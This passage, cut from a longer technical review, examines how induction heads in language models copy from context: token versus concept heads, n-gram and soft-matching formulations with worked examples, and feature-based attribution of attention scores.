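Some correlation between copying concepts and attending to their last tokens was inevitable, since a head can't copy "inals" without reading from a position that has information about it. Longer words are more informative because the two scores can involve different tokens. For "windowpane", the causal score measures the gain in "p", while the matching score measures attention to "ane". A head that scores high on both reads the final token and makes a middle one more likely. This fits the token erasure account, in which the last token's state identifies the word and later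 layers recover the spelling.

These measurements cover where a concept head attends and what its output does, but not how it finds the end of the right word. The previous-token head of the original circuit can't supply that match, and Feucht and colleagues don't identify what does.

### Removing each set

The main evidence for two routes comes from ablation. Feucht and colleagues built prompts they call vocabulary lists. A prompt might give ten French words, then a numbered list of English translations for the first nine, leaving the model to fill in the tenth. Other versions asked for synonyms, antonyms, or the same English words in capitals or title case. Two more asked the model to copy items exactly, either English words or nonsense made from random tokens, such as "exSh".

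They ran 1,024 prompts per task and marked only the first token of each answer. In the tasks that change the word, they left out pairs whose two words start with the same token, because a token head could have got those right by copying. They then removed the top heads in each ranking, in growing numbers, by replacing each head's output at every position with its average over 1,024 documents. In Llama-2-7b, accuracy changed as follows:

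| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | stays high | falls |
| Synonyms | unaffected | falls |
| Antonyms | stays high | falls |
| Capitals and title case | stays high | stays high |
| Copying English words | stays high | stays high |
| Copying nonsense | falls | stays high |

The contrast between translation and nonsense copying makes this result strong. Removing the concept heads hurt translation, but removing the token heads hurt nonsense copying and spared translation. Both results therefore can't be explained by translation being harder and suffering first from any damage to the model. They also can't be explained by one set of heads mattering more than the other.

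Models could still copy English words after either set of heads was ablated. The dual-route account predicts this, since a model can copy "salmon" either by its tokens or by its meaning. It also predicts that copying would fail if both sets were ablated, but these experiments didn't test that because they ablated only one set at a time.

Scoring only the first token makes sense for comparing tasks, but it doesn't show that the damaged model could finish the word. Accuracy is also measured relative to the intact model, and Llama-2-7b was poor at synonyms even when intact. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved much like Llama-2-7b, while Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results.

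A low score on translation could also mean that the model had lost the information that its task was to translate. Feucht and colleagues found that tasks involving meaning, such as translation, also need function vector heads, which carry information about what task to do. So ablating concept heads shows that these tasks depend on them, but showing that concept heads carry the meaning requires a different experiment.

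### Paraphrasing instead of copying

The prediction about deep dyslexia is easiest to see in longer text. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b a sentence twice to encourage copying, then let it write the sentence again with its top 32 token heads removed, out of 1,024 heads in all. The model paraphrased the sentence, changing "in many cases have caught myself borrowing" to "I have caught myself many times borrowing". It also dropped a clause and moved a phrase, but kept most of the meaning.

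With 32 token heads removed, Llama-3-8b similarly rewrote a short Python loop as a single line that does the same job. The other three models' attempts were not equivalent to the original loop.

Word lists produced an even closer parallel to Marshall and Newcombe's patient. Instead of repeating a list that began with "hospital", "visage" and "unlucky", Llama-2-7b wrote a short story about a woman in hospital whose face was covered in bandages after an unlucky accident. It had replaced "visage" with "face", the same sort of error as reading BUCKET as "pail". On the same kind of list, Llama-3-8b repeated the words but left out the numbers, while OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b reproduced none of the words.

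These are individual samples, and the researchers chose to remove 32 heads because that produced the effect without stopping the models from copying altogether. For Pythia-6.9b, they had to reduce the number to 16 to get a faithful paraphrase. They don't report how often a model keeps the meaning after these heads are removed, or what happens after removing 32 other heads. The paraphrases also don't prove that concept heads produced them, because a model could pick up the gist of a sentence in some other way. A better test would be to remove some of the concept heads as well and check whether the meaning is also lost. Still, the errors are of the predicted kind. Llama-2-7b didn't produce unrelated text or break off, as a model that had lost its only means of copying might have.

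### Moving a meaning between languages

To find out what information concept heads carry, Feucht and colleagues patched the heads' outputs from one translation prompt into another, following a 2024 method from Clément Dumas and colleagues. The source prompt gives five Spanish words with their Italian translations, then asks for the Italian for "niño" (child). The base prompt does the same from Japanese to Chinese, with a different word to translate. The researchers recorded the outputs of the top concept heads at the end of the source prompt and substituted them at the end of the base prompt. They repeated the substitution for each of the ten tokens the model generated.

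The patched model tended to write the Chinese for "child". It should have answered in Italian if the heads carried a particular Italian word, or gone on translating the Japanese word if they carried nothing relevant. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the heads were carrying the word's meaning, not its form in any one language. Patching function vector heads in the same way can change the language of the answer without changing its meaning.

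The effect in Llama-2-7b was strongest with about 80 heads, when the model gave the source word in Chinese almost 40% of the time, according to Feucht. That is close to its normal accuracy at translating from Japanese to Chinese, and a patched model could hardly do much better because it still has to find the Chinese word itself. In the ablations, removing about 80 concept heads also separated translation most clearly from nonsense copying. The two experiments aren't independent, because they use the same ranking of heads, but they test it in different ways and give similar estimates of how many heads are relevant.

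The patching shows that the heads' output is not tied to the language of the prompt it came from, and this is the strongest evidence that they copy something other than tokens. The marking was generous, however, accepting any of several synonyms and any answer that contained the expected word or formed part of it. The effect also varied with the languages, and it was weakest from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one. The experiment does not show that the representation is neutral between languages, because a meaning stored in a somewhat English form could still come out in Chinese. The models learned mostly from English text, and the researchers acknowledge that the models' representations probably lean towards English.

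The result also helps explain why the translation head that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022 had a low copying score. A head that writes a meaning would need later layers to turn that meaning into a word, as they guessed. But the head also did well at prefix matching on random tokens, so it wasn't purely a concept head.

### Turning head weights into a transformation

These experiments all ran the heads on prompts. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht and colleagues instead used the weights of the same heads in Llama-2-7b outside any copying task.

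The method follows from the formula for a head's output. If a head puts all its attention on position $j$, it writes $W_O W_V x_j$ into the residual stream. The product $W_O W_V$ therefore extracts from any hidden state whatever that head would copy from it. Adding up the products for the top 80 concept heads gives one matrix, the concept lens:

$$L_{C} = \sum_{(l,h)\in C} W_O^{(l,h)}\, W_V^{(l,h)}$$

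where $C$ is now the set of heads. The top 80 token heads give a token lens in the same way. When all the heads are in one layer, multiplying a state by the lens gives exactly the sum of what they would write. These heads are in several layers, so applying them all to a state from one layer is a shortcut. The paper justifies it by saying that it has worked in practice, possibly because models represent information in similar ways across their middle layers.

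The lens can show what a state means. For example, Feucht and colleagues applied it to the state at "inals", the end of "cardinals", and converted the result into vocabulary tokens. Depending on the prompt, the top tokens were related to sport, the Catholic Church or birds.

The main test was analogy arithmetic, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues made famous in 2013 with word2vec, a method of representing words as vectors. If the difference between the vectors for a country and its capital is always the same, then Athens − Greece + China should be close to Beijing. Feucht and colleagues put each word after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to", took the state at the word's last token, and multiplied it by a lens. They then did the arithmetic and checked whether the nearest word was the right one. They considered only the words in that task, which makes the test easier than searching the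 whole vocabulary.

The reported accuracy for arithmetic of this kind is 80% with the concept lens and 47% with the untransformed states. On capital cities, the arithmetic did as well as the model did after five worked examples. The concept lens also beat the token lens and the sum of all the model's $W_O W_V$ products on capitals and on family words such as "uncle" and "aunt", so the improvement depends on which heads go into the sum. The token lens did better on changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding".

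Both the token lens and the concept lens could make nouns plural, which changes the meaning as well as the spelling. Only the token lens could turn the verb "search" into "searches", where the ending mostly marks agreement with the subject.

The method fails on many other relations. It can't work for opposites, because if a fixed step $v$ led from every word to its opposite, then "possible" + $v$ = "impossible" and "impossible" + $v$ = "possible". Adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, so the step would have to be zero. Many-to-one relations, such as a word and its first letter, don't fit a fixed step either. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens had an advantage over the sum of all the heads. Some failures are harder to explain. The arithmetic was less accurate on present participles than on capital cities, even though participles seem simpler, and the wrong answer was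 often one of the words in the sum.

This is useful support for the dual-route account because the heads were selected by ranking them on copying repeated words, a task that doesn't guarantee that their weights will separate meaning from spelling. However, the lens uses only the OV circuit and ignores queries and keys, so the arithmetic doesn't show what determines where either kind of head attends.

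Strictly speaking, the lenses don't pick out subspaces, although the paper's title uses the word. Each head's product has a rank of at most 128, so its outputs vary in at most 128 independent directions. But the sum over 80 heads uses all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, so multiplying by it doesn't confine a state to a smaller space. Feucht acknowledges this in the slides. However, accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers kept only the 256 strongest directions of each summed matrix.

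Two heads could fill 256 dimensions, and the lens combines 80 heads. Either a few of the heads account for most of the effect in these tasks, or many of them write into the same directions. In the second case, the shared directions might be a better unit of analysis than the heads.

### Whole heads, ranked by effect

The dual-route account treats the attention head as the smallest unit and attributes functions to sets of heads. It assigns heads to these sets by their causal scores. A concept head is one whose output makes the second token of a concept more likely. Such heads also tend to attend to the ends of words, but this is an empirical finding and not part of the definition. Olsson and colleagues, by contrast, included attending to the right position in their definition of an induction head.

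The number of heads in a set depends on the experiment, with 32 token heads used for paraphrasing in Llama-2-7b and 80 concept heads for translation. The argument for separate heads doesn't depend on an exact number, but it requires that the highest-ranked heads of each type have mostly one function, because ablating a head removes everything it does.

Other researchers also use the attention head as their unit of study. *Translation Heads* (2026) ablates separate groups of "translation heads" and "language heads" in two small Llama models to study meaning and language separately. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* finds that concept heads still develop when training encourages token copying much less. This would be surprising if concept heads were only a refinement of token heads.

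*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) extended the two-route idea to whether a model keeps using the right pronoun for a person after someone else's pronoun has appeared. Removing 11 concept heads cut accuracy to 0.16 in both OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, and removing 29 cut it to 0.30 in Qwen-7B. Such large drops from so few heads suggest that the function is concentrated in a small part of each model.

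They don't show that these are the heads that copy "cardinals". The pronoun study ranked heads by how much they raised the probability of the correct pronoun, without the test on the token after next. A pronoun such as "she" is usually a single token, so that test wouldn't apply. The two studies use the same name for the heads and the same method of ranking them, but they may have picked out different heads. Running both rankings on one model would show whether they did.

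## The case for one matching rule that varies in length and strictness

Induction heads that behave differently could all be applying one rule with different settings. On this view, each head compares the most recent tokens with earlier stretches of the text and copies whatever followed the stretches that match. Heads differ in length, which is how many recent tokens they compare, and in strictness, which is how little weight they give to partial matches. The original induction head has a length of one and accepts only an exact match. An n-gram head has a greater length, and a loose head gives some weight to partial matches.

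Unlike the dual-route account, this one gives a formula. Researchers can train small models on sequences for which they know the best possible prediction, then check whether the models learn the rule. It is harder to tell how much of the behavior of heads in large language models follows the rule.

### Counting what came next

The idea goes back to n-gram models, which were the standard language models before neural networks. An n-gram model predicts a token from the n − 1 tokens before it. A unigram model uses only how often each token occurs. A bigram model counts what has followed the current token, and a trigram model counts what has followed the last two. Traditional n-gram models take these counts from a large body of training text, but an induction head has only the prompt to count from.

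Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, designed a task in which counting within the prompt is close to the best strategy. They generated each training sequence from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The chains had two or three symbols, and the transition probabilities were new for every sequence, so a model couldn't memorise them and had to estimate them from the sequence itself. If the current symbol is 2, and earlier in the sequence 1 has followed 2 three times and 3 has followed it once, a bigram count gives 1 a probability of three quarters, before any adjustment for the small sample.

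Two-layer models without MLPs learned to do this with the familiar induction circuit. The second layer averages over every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, so its output reflects how often each token has followed it. Edelman and colleagues call these heads statistical induction heads. They differ from the original induction head mainly in the data. When the same token always follows the current one, averaging the followers amounts to copying that token.

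The models learned in stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability, and then their predictions came to resemble unigram counts. After a long plateau, the loss fell sharply and the predictions came to resemble bigram counts. One-layer models never reached this bigram stage. When the next symbol depended on the last two, models with three heads per layer went through uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram stages. Models with a single head per layer got no further than bigrams.

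These stages suggest that the strategies are closely related, as does a simplified model in the same paper, which computes unigram counts with one choice of weights and bigram counts with another. However, the unigram stage doesn't seem to help models reach the next stage, since they learned faster on sequences where unigram counts carried no information.

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, found longer matches in models trained on small artificial languages. They generated each language with a random automaton, a machine that moves among 4 to 12 states and emits a symbol at each step. A model was given 10 to 20 strings from a new language and had to predict each next symbol. In an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token. Together they could pass the identities of the previous two tokens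 to each position. The head in layer 5 then attended to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens, so after "nh" it attended to whatever had followed "nh" before. Akyürek and colleagues call such heads n-gram heads.

The head didn't seem to select tokens that the automaton had produced from the same state, as it might have if the model had worked out how the language was generated. The model's outputs also looked more like the result of counting than of working out the automaton. On a scale from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones, a 12-layer transformer was 0.21 from a trigram model and 0.36 from the true probabilities. It was closest, at 0.16, to a small network that received unigram, bigram and trigram frequencies and learned how to combine them. So the transformer was probably combining counts for sequences of several lengths rather than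 using trigram counts alone.

Akyürek and colleagues then built n-gram heads with fixed attention into 340-million-parameter language models and trained them on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text. The heads matched one, two or three tokens exactly. Adding them reduced a transformer's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, by 6.7%, from 16.96 to 15.82. In a model with a different kind of attention, heads that matched only one token reduced perplexity by 0.7%, while heads of all three lengths reduced it by 2.6%. Longer matches therefore help predict ordinary text. But if the transformer had already learned to make full use of longer matches, adding the heads by hand should have helped less. The experiment is therefore better evidence that n-gram heads are useful than that ordinary training produces them.

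### Giving partial matches some weight

Exact counting often has too little data to work with. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion possible pairs, so most pairs in a prompt will not have occurred there before, and a counting model will have no counts for them. Even when a pair has occurred once, that is too little evidence to treat the token that followed it as certain. Designers of n-gram models dealt with this by smoothing, which means moving some probability to tokens that the exact counts would rule out.

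D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that an induction circuit can smooth its counts without any extra parts. They proved this for a "disentangled" transformer, which has no MLPs and in which each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it. To compare the last $k$ tokens, the circuit works as follows:

1. The first layer has $k$ heads. The first copies the token one place back, the second copies the token two places back, and so on. Each position then holds its own token and the $k$ tokens before it, in separate blocks.
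2. The second layer has one head. For each position, it compares the last $k$ tokens of the text with the $k$ tokens before that position, place by place. If the tokens $r$ places back agree, the attention score rises by $\beta_r$.
3. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each agreement multiplies the position's attention weight by $\exp(\beta_r)$.
4. The head copies the tokens at these positions, each in proportion to its weight.

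Let $x_T$ be the current token. The places at which position $s$ matches, and the weight it receives before softmax makes the weights add up to one, are

$$M_s = \{\, r \le k : x_{T-r+1} = x_{s-r} \,\}, \qquad w_s = \exp\Big(\sum_{r \in M_s} \beta_r\Big)$$

The probability of a next token $m$ is then

$$P(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{s:\,x_s = m} w_s}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{s} w_s}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $s$ runs over the positions that have $k$ tokens before them, including the current one. The terms with $\kappa$ come from attention to a special token at the start of the text. Without a start token, they disappear.

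Suppose the sequence is A B C B A B with no start token, and let $k = 2$ and $\exp(\beta) = 3$ for both places. The head compares the last two tokens, A B, with the two tokens before each position.

| Position | Token | Two tokens before it | Agreement with A B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | A B | both places | 9 |
| 4 | B | B C | neither | 1 |
| 5 | A | C B | most recent token only | 3 |
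| 6 | B | B A | neither | 1 |

C has a total weight of 9, A has 3 and B has 2, so their probabilities are 9/14, 3/14 and 2/14. Changing the two values of $\beta$ changes the prediction:

| Setting | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\exp(\beta) = 3$ for both places | 9/14 | 3/14 | 2/14 |
| $\beta$ very large for both places | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\beta = 0$ for both places | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| $\beta$ very large for the most recent token, 0 for the one before | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

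The rule becomes trigram counting when $\beta$ is very large, because the exact match outweighs everything else, and unigram counting when $\beta = 0$, because the context has no effect. The last row is plain one-token induction. B has occurred twice before, followed once by C and once by A, so C and A are equally likely. The stages that Edelman and colleagues saw in training are therefore all settings of this formula, although their measurements don't show that the models moved smoothly from one setting to the next.

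This construction simplifies real models by treating the head's output as the list of probabilities, whereas an ordinary head is only one of many components that add to the logits. The formula therefore describes an ordinary head's attention more directly than it describes the model's predictions.

### The link with older smoothing methods

The start token provides the simplest kind of smoothing. In the construction, its embedding represents every token in the vocabulary equally, so attention to it adds the same small amount to each token's score. With a very large $\beta$ and a suitable $\kappa$, this is equivalent to adding a constant, called a pseudo-count, to every exact count. In the example, without the start token, a single occurrence would give C a probability of 1. Adding one to each count gives C a probability of 2/4, and A and B 1/4 each.

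Partial matches provide a subtler kind, close to a method that Frederick Jelinek published in 1980, now known as Jelinek-Mercer smoothing. It calculates a unigram prediction, a bigram prediction and so on, then takes a weighted average of them. When $\beta$ is the same for every place, D'Angelo and colleagues show that their formula is also a weighted average:

$$P(m) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \lambda_i\, q_i(m), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\gamma^i K_i}{\sum_{j=0}^{k} \gamma^j K_j}, \qquad \gamma = e^{\beta} - 1$$

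Here $K_i$ is the number of ways to pick a position and $i$ places at which it matches, and $q_i(m)$ is the share of those picks in which the token at the position is $m$. In the example, $\gamma = 2$ and the counts are $K_0 = 4$, $K_1 = 3$ and $K_2 = 1$, so the three predictions have weights of 4/14, 6/14 and 4/14. C has a probability of 1/4 in the first, 2/3 in the second and 1 in the third, and the weighted average is 9/14, as before.

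Jelinek-Mercer smoothing uses the same mixing weights for every text, whereas here the weights depend on how many matches the text contains. The head also counts matches with gaps, while Jelinek-Mercer smoothing counts only unbroken matches that end at the most recent token. The matches with gaps are why C has probability 2/3 in the second prediction. An ordinary bigram count would split the probability equally between C and A, but the head gives C more because A also stood two places before C.

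Katz back-off, from 1987, uses a shorter match only when no longer one has occurred. The head does much the same when $\beta$ is very large, without a separate instruction to back off. If no position matches at every place, the positions with the most matches dominate. The resemblance is not exact, because with equal values of $\beta$ a position that matches only the older token counts as much as one that matches only the most recent token.

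### Do trained models learn this rule?

A proof that a circuit can exist doesn't show that training finds it. D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on sequences of five symbols in which the next symbol depended on the last two. They compared three two-layer models:

- **the construction**, with its weights set by hand except for $\beta$;
- **a disentangled transformer** with the same layout, trained from scratch;
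- **a standard transformer** with an ordinary residual stream, an MLP and normalisation.

They first drew the probabilities for each pair of symbols independently, so knowing what followed "A B" didn't help predict what followed "C B". The best possible strategy here is to count exact matches and add one to each count. Without a start token, the construction did badly on short sequences when $\beta$ was very large, just as exact counting does. When the researchers adjusted $\beta$ to the length of the sequence, its predictions were close to the best possible. Stricter matching works better when there is more evidence to match, so by their formula each agreement should multiply a position's weight by about 8 after 64 symbols and by about 83 after 1,000.

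Partial matches in this test carry no information about the pair in question, but they help because they come from many unrelated pairs. The mixture is roughly even across symbols, so it works as a rough substitute for adding a constant. With a start token, the construction could add the constant directly and do well even with strict matching. The trained models behaved similarly to the construction, spreading attention over partial matches when there was no start token and attending to exact matches and the start token when there was one.

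In the second test, pairs that ended in the same symbol tended to have similar followers, so partial matches were now informative. All three models beat every version of exact counting with a fixed constant added. The construction had only two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, but did as well as the fully trained models. The trained models spread their attention over partial matches even when a start token was available. Their first-layer heads copied the tokens one and two places back, as the construction requires.

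The learned weight $\beta_1$ was larger than $\beta_2$, so agreement on the most recent symbol counted for more than agreement on the older one. D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that this weighting suits data in which the most recent symbol determines which pairs resemble each other, but they don't claim to have proved that it is optimal.

These results are strong evidence that small transformers, including ones with ordinary parts, can learn soft matching. They are weaker evidence that larger models learn soft matching of tokens. The researchers point out that the symbols in their task are interchangeable. Swapping all the As and Bs would change nothing, which favours a rule that checks only whether two tokens are the same. Words are not interchangeable, so a model trained on language could benefit from treating "sofa" and "couch" as a near match. The models in these experiments had no reason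 to learn such near matches.

### Match length in a pretrained model

The most direct evidence from a model trained on ordinary text is in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, which measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. For each earlier position, it recorded how many tokens just before that position matched the most recent tokens. It divided the attention to the position by the head's average attention at that distance. On average across heads, a position received 1.71 times the usual attention after a one-token match, 3.80 times after a two-token match, and 4.6 times after a match of three or more.

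The increase was also common among individual heads. Of 107 heads that strongly favoured positions after a one-token match, 101 favoured longer matches by a further factor of at least 1.5. The study interprets this as the exponential weighting in D'Angelo and colleagues' formula.

The measurements support that interpretation only up to two tokens. In all 13 of the distant-reading heads for which the study gives separate figures, a two-token match drew between two and nine times as much attention as a one-token match, but a match of three or more drew only 0.8 to 1.3 times as much as a two-token match. If every matching token multiplied attention by the same factor, attention should have kept rising. Some of these heads may have had little attention left to add, but that is unlikely for those where even the longest matches drew only about four times the usual amount. More likely, most of these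 heads compare about two tokens.

This kind of matching accounts for little of the model's attention. About 60% of the heads' attention went to the first token and other idle positions. Of the rest, 1.7% went to the token after the last occurrence of the current token, the target of a classic induction head. The broader rule accounts for more than that, because it also gives weight to earlier occurrences and partial matches. The share of attention also doesn't measure importance, because a head that rarely finds a match could matter a great deal when it does. The study ablated no heads, so it can't show whether this happens.

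### Induction heads that use more of the context

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested pretrained models on sequences where one-token induction isn't enough. They arranged a few random tokens in several fixed orders, or chunks, such as "bca" and "cba", and repeated the chunks in a random sequence. Because "c" is followed by "a" in one chunk and by "b" in the other, a head that attends equally to everything that has followed "c" can't predict which comes next. In a harder version, the chunks came in repeating arrangements, so a model had to use the order of the chunks as well as the tokens inside them to predict the start of the next chunk.

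The main experiments used three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. All three learned to predict both kinds of sequence within the prompt, and each had two types of induction head. Static heads, mostly in early layers, attended to all the tokens that had followed the current token earlier in the prompt. Adaptive heads, in later layers, came to attend more to those from the right kind of chunk. Replacing the output of all induction heads with zero reduced the two smaller models to chance performance and severely impaired the largest, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm. The researchers also repeated some of the experiments on four models from other families.

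Saanum and colleagues describe adaptive heads as learning what to attend to, but a matching rule that never changes may explain their behavior more simply. A head that compares several tokens will attend to the wrong places until the right chunk has appeared once, and will then become more accurate as the prompt supplies more matches.

One of their ablations fits this explanation well. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they removed a single head that attends to the previous token and examined an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mainly to tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right chunk. In the formula's terms, it kept the match on the current token and lost the matches further back. A chain of previous-token heads could supply those longer matches, as in the model Akyürek and colleagues studied.

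Their own explanation is that the model identifies which chunk it is in. They trained linear probes on the outputs of individual heads to tell whether the current chunk was of the same type as the one before, and for some heads the probes were more than 90% accurate. Removing the heads with the most accurate probes also made the induction heads worse at choosing the right chunk. But this doesn't rule out token matching, because the tokens before a position usually reveal which chunk it belongs to. Token matching would be more difficult in the harder sequences, because the chunks had four tokens and a match would have to include tokens from the previous chunk.

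A test in English is harder to explain by token matching. One prompt mentions visits to San Antonio, with the Alamo, and San Francisco, with the Golden Gate Bridge. It then says that seeing the Alamo made the writer realise "how much I liked San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head attended to both about equally. This prompt alone is a poor test because "I visited San" and "I liked San" also match at the word "I", which would favour "Antonio" under any rule that allows gaps. But the test used 16 prompts, each with the two options in both orders, so such advantages should largely cancel out. In another prompt, the model has to choose between David Chen and David Lee, given that the surname has three letters. The adaptive heads still favoured the right answer overall, which matching the last few tokens can't explain.

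The position at "Antonio" can't contain anything about the Alamo from the text either, because the Alamo comes later and attention runs only backwards. The final "San" must therefore carry information that points to San Antonio, drawn from the earlier sentence or from what the model learned in training. The head is matching that information as well as the token "San".

### What matching by token and position leaves out

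The novels provide similar evidence on ordinary prose. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* compared 16 heads in Mistral-7B, whose attention was especially useful for predicting the next word, with a rule that selects the earlier occurrence of the current token with the longest matching run of tokens before it. The heads and the rule selected the same occurrence only about half the time. In about 80% of the cases where the heads led to the right word and the rule didn't, the token before the occurrence selected by the heads didn't match the token before the current one. In one example, the heads completed "to pay the" with "coach" from "to tell the coach", earlier in the same scene.

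These examples overstate the case somewhat. The study selected them because the token rule had failed, so low overlap was to be expected. The study also didn't measure how common low overlap is among all the occurrences the heads could have chosen. But copying from the heads' choices improved predictions by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with at most 0.96 for four rules based only on the text. The heads evidently use some information that those rules lack, and the examples suggest that it concerns the scene or the person being discussed.

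Exact words seem to matter more at a distance. When a question named an item by the same word as the text, Mistral-7B answered correctly about nine times in ten, even with 32,000 tokens between the two. When the question only described the item, the model did as well at 1,000 tokens but almost always failed at 32,000. These results measure the model's answers rather than the behavior of particular heads, but they suggest that strictness can vary with distance as well as between heads.

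*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a different problem, in which the tokens match but their positions don't. The paper studies a small transformer trained on facts such as "kc=f", where the letters stand for elements of a mathematical group and "kc" is the product of k and c. The letters' meanings changed between sequences, so the model had to work from the facts in the prompt. If the prompt already contained "kc=f", one head attended to "f" and copied it. Patching this head's output into a prompt without the fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08.

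In many groups, the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so "ck=f" also gives the answer to "kc=". When the prompt contained only the reversed fact, the same head copied the answer from it, with an average effect of 0.48. When both versions were present, it attended to the exact match. The head was matching rather than doing algebra, since more than 97% of the time it promoted the token it attended to, even in groups where order matters and the copied answer was wrong.

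This partly supports the idea of a single rule, because one head handles both the strict and the loose case and favors the strict one. But the formula in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* can't produce the loose case. It compares tokens place by place, and "kc=" and "ck=" agree only at the equals sign, which comes before every answer in the prompt. The formula would give more weight to a fact such as "kd=g", which also has "k" in the right place. That would favor a wrong answer, since in a group kc and kd can't be equal unless c and d are.

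A matching rule could handle this if the same token in a different place also increased the weight, but by less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each match in the same place multiplied the weight by 100 and each match in the swapped place by 30. Leaving aside the equals sign, the exact fact would have a weight of 10,000, the reversed fact 900, and a fact with one letter in the right place 100. An attention head could compute this because the first layer stores the copied tokens in separate blocks and the QK circuit can compare any block with any other. The attention patterns that Todd and colleagues report are compatible with such a rule but don't establish it.

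Translation needs a bigger change. Since a word and its translation may share no tokens and differ in length, no arrangement of places would make them match. The head would have to compare whole words or phrases, using vectors that are similar when the meanings are. In the formula, this means replacing the yes-or-no test of whether two tokens are the same with a degree of similarity between two hidden states:

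$$w_s = \exp\Big(\sum_{r} \beta_r\, \mathrm{sim}(h_{T-r+1},\, h_{s-r})\Big)$$

where $h_j$ is the state at position $j$, and $r$ now counts back in words or phrases instead of tokens. This only covers where the head attends, not what its OV circuit writes.

In this form, the rule could cover translation, the San Antonio prompt and the coach in the novel, but it explains much less. Every attention head computes some kind of similarity between a query and a key, so calling induction a similarity match is not very informative unless we specify which properties of the two positions have to agree.

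## The case for describing every variant by its features

Calling induction a similarity match becomes informative once we say which properties must match, and we can use features to do this. On this view, literal and fuzzy induction heads do the same calculation on different features. A literal head matches features such as "the current token is *Aunt*", while a fuzzy one matches features such as "this word names a relative".

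Anthropic's interpretability team has made this case most clearly. In a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah, who also worked on the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, rewrote the original circuit in terms of features. He gives every feature X two companions. The feature prev(X) records that X was present one token earlier, and say(X) makes the model more likely to output something that has X. The circuit then has three parts:

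- The previous-token head's OV circuit turns X into prev(X).
- The induction head's QK circuit matches X at the current position with prev(X) at an earlier one.
- The induction head's OV circuit takes whatever feature Y it finds at the earlier position and turns it into say(Y).

If X is "the token is *w*" and Y is "the token is *ax*", this is the circuit that completes "waxwing", but none of the three parts requires X or Y to be a token. Olah also allows for matches on features two tokens back, which would cover n-gram heads. He proposed this in a note but did not test it there. Testing it requires a way to identify which features made a head attend to a particular position.

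### Breaking an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, provide one, which they call QK attribution. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The rewriting is only approximate, so the state at position $t$ becomes

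$$x_t = \sum_f a_f(t)\, v_f + b + e_t$$

Here $v_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, and $a_f(t)$ is its activation, which is zero for most features at any one position. The bias $b$ is the same at every position, and the error $e_t$ is whatever the dictionary does not capture.

The attention score multiplies a vector at the current position by a vector at an earlier one. Replacing both vectors with their sums and multiplying out the brackets gives

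$$s_{t,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\Big[\sum_f \sum_g a_f(t)\, a_g(j)\; v_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_g \;+\; \text{terms that contain } b \text{ or } e\Big]$$

Each term pairs something at the current position (the query side) with something at the earlier position (the key side). The terms add up to exactly the head's score, so a researcher can sort them by size to find which pairs contributed most. A term that pairs the query-side bias with a key-side feature measures how much that feature adds to the score whatever the current token is. Large error terms mean the score depends on something missing from the dictionary.

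This analysis needs some adjustments for real models. Many normalise the hidden states before computing queries and keys, and Kamath and colleagues treat this step as linear for the prompt being studied. Many also use rotary position embeddings, which make the interaction between two features depend on the distance between their tokens.

Suppose a text mentions Doctor Patel and Mr Jones, then reaches "Doctor" again. The table uses invented numbers to break down the score that a head gives to "Patel". The interaction column already includes the division by $\sqrt{d}$.

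| At the second "Doctor" | At "Patel" | Activations | Interaction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | follows "Doctor" | 2 × 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| title | surname | 1 × 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| bias | surname | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| doctor | surname | 2 × 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| title | follows "Doctor" | 1 × 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| everything else, including error | | | | −0.5 |

The score for "Patel" is 5.2. Suppose "Jones" has the same surname feature and the same −0.5, but no feature that interacts with "doctor" or "title" as "follows 'Doctor'" does. Its score is 1.9, which is 3.3 lower, so after softmax "Patel" gets $e^{3.3} \approx 27$ times as much attention as "Jones".

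The pairing of "title" with "surname" ranks second in the table, but it doesn't affect the choice between Patel and Jones because it adds 1.2 to both scores. A ranked list of pairs therefore explains why a position scored highly, but not necessarily why it scored higher than the alternatives.

The matching rule of D'Angelo and colleagues is a special case of this sum in which each feature represents which token is at a given position, and only features for the same token interact.

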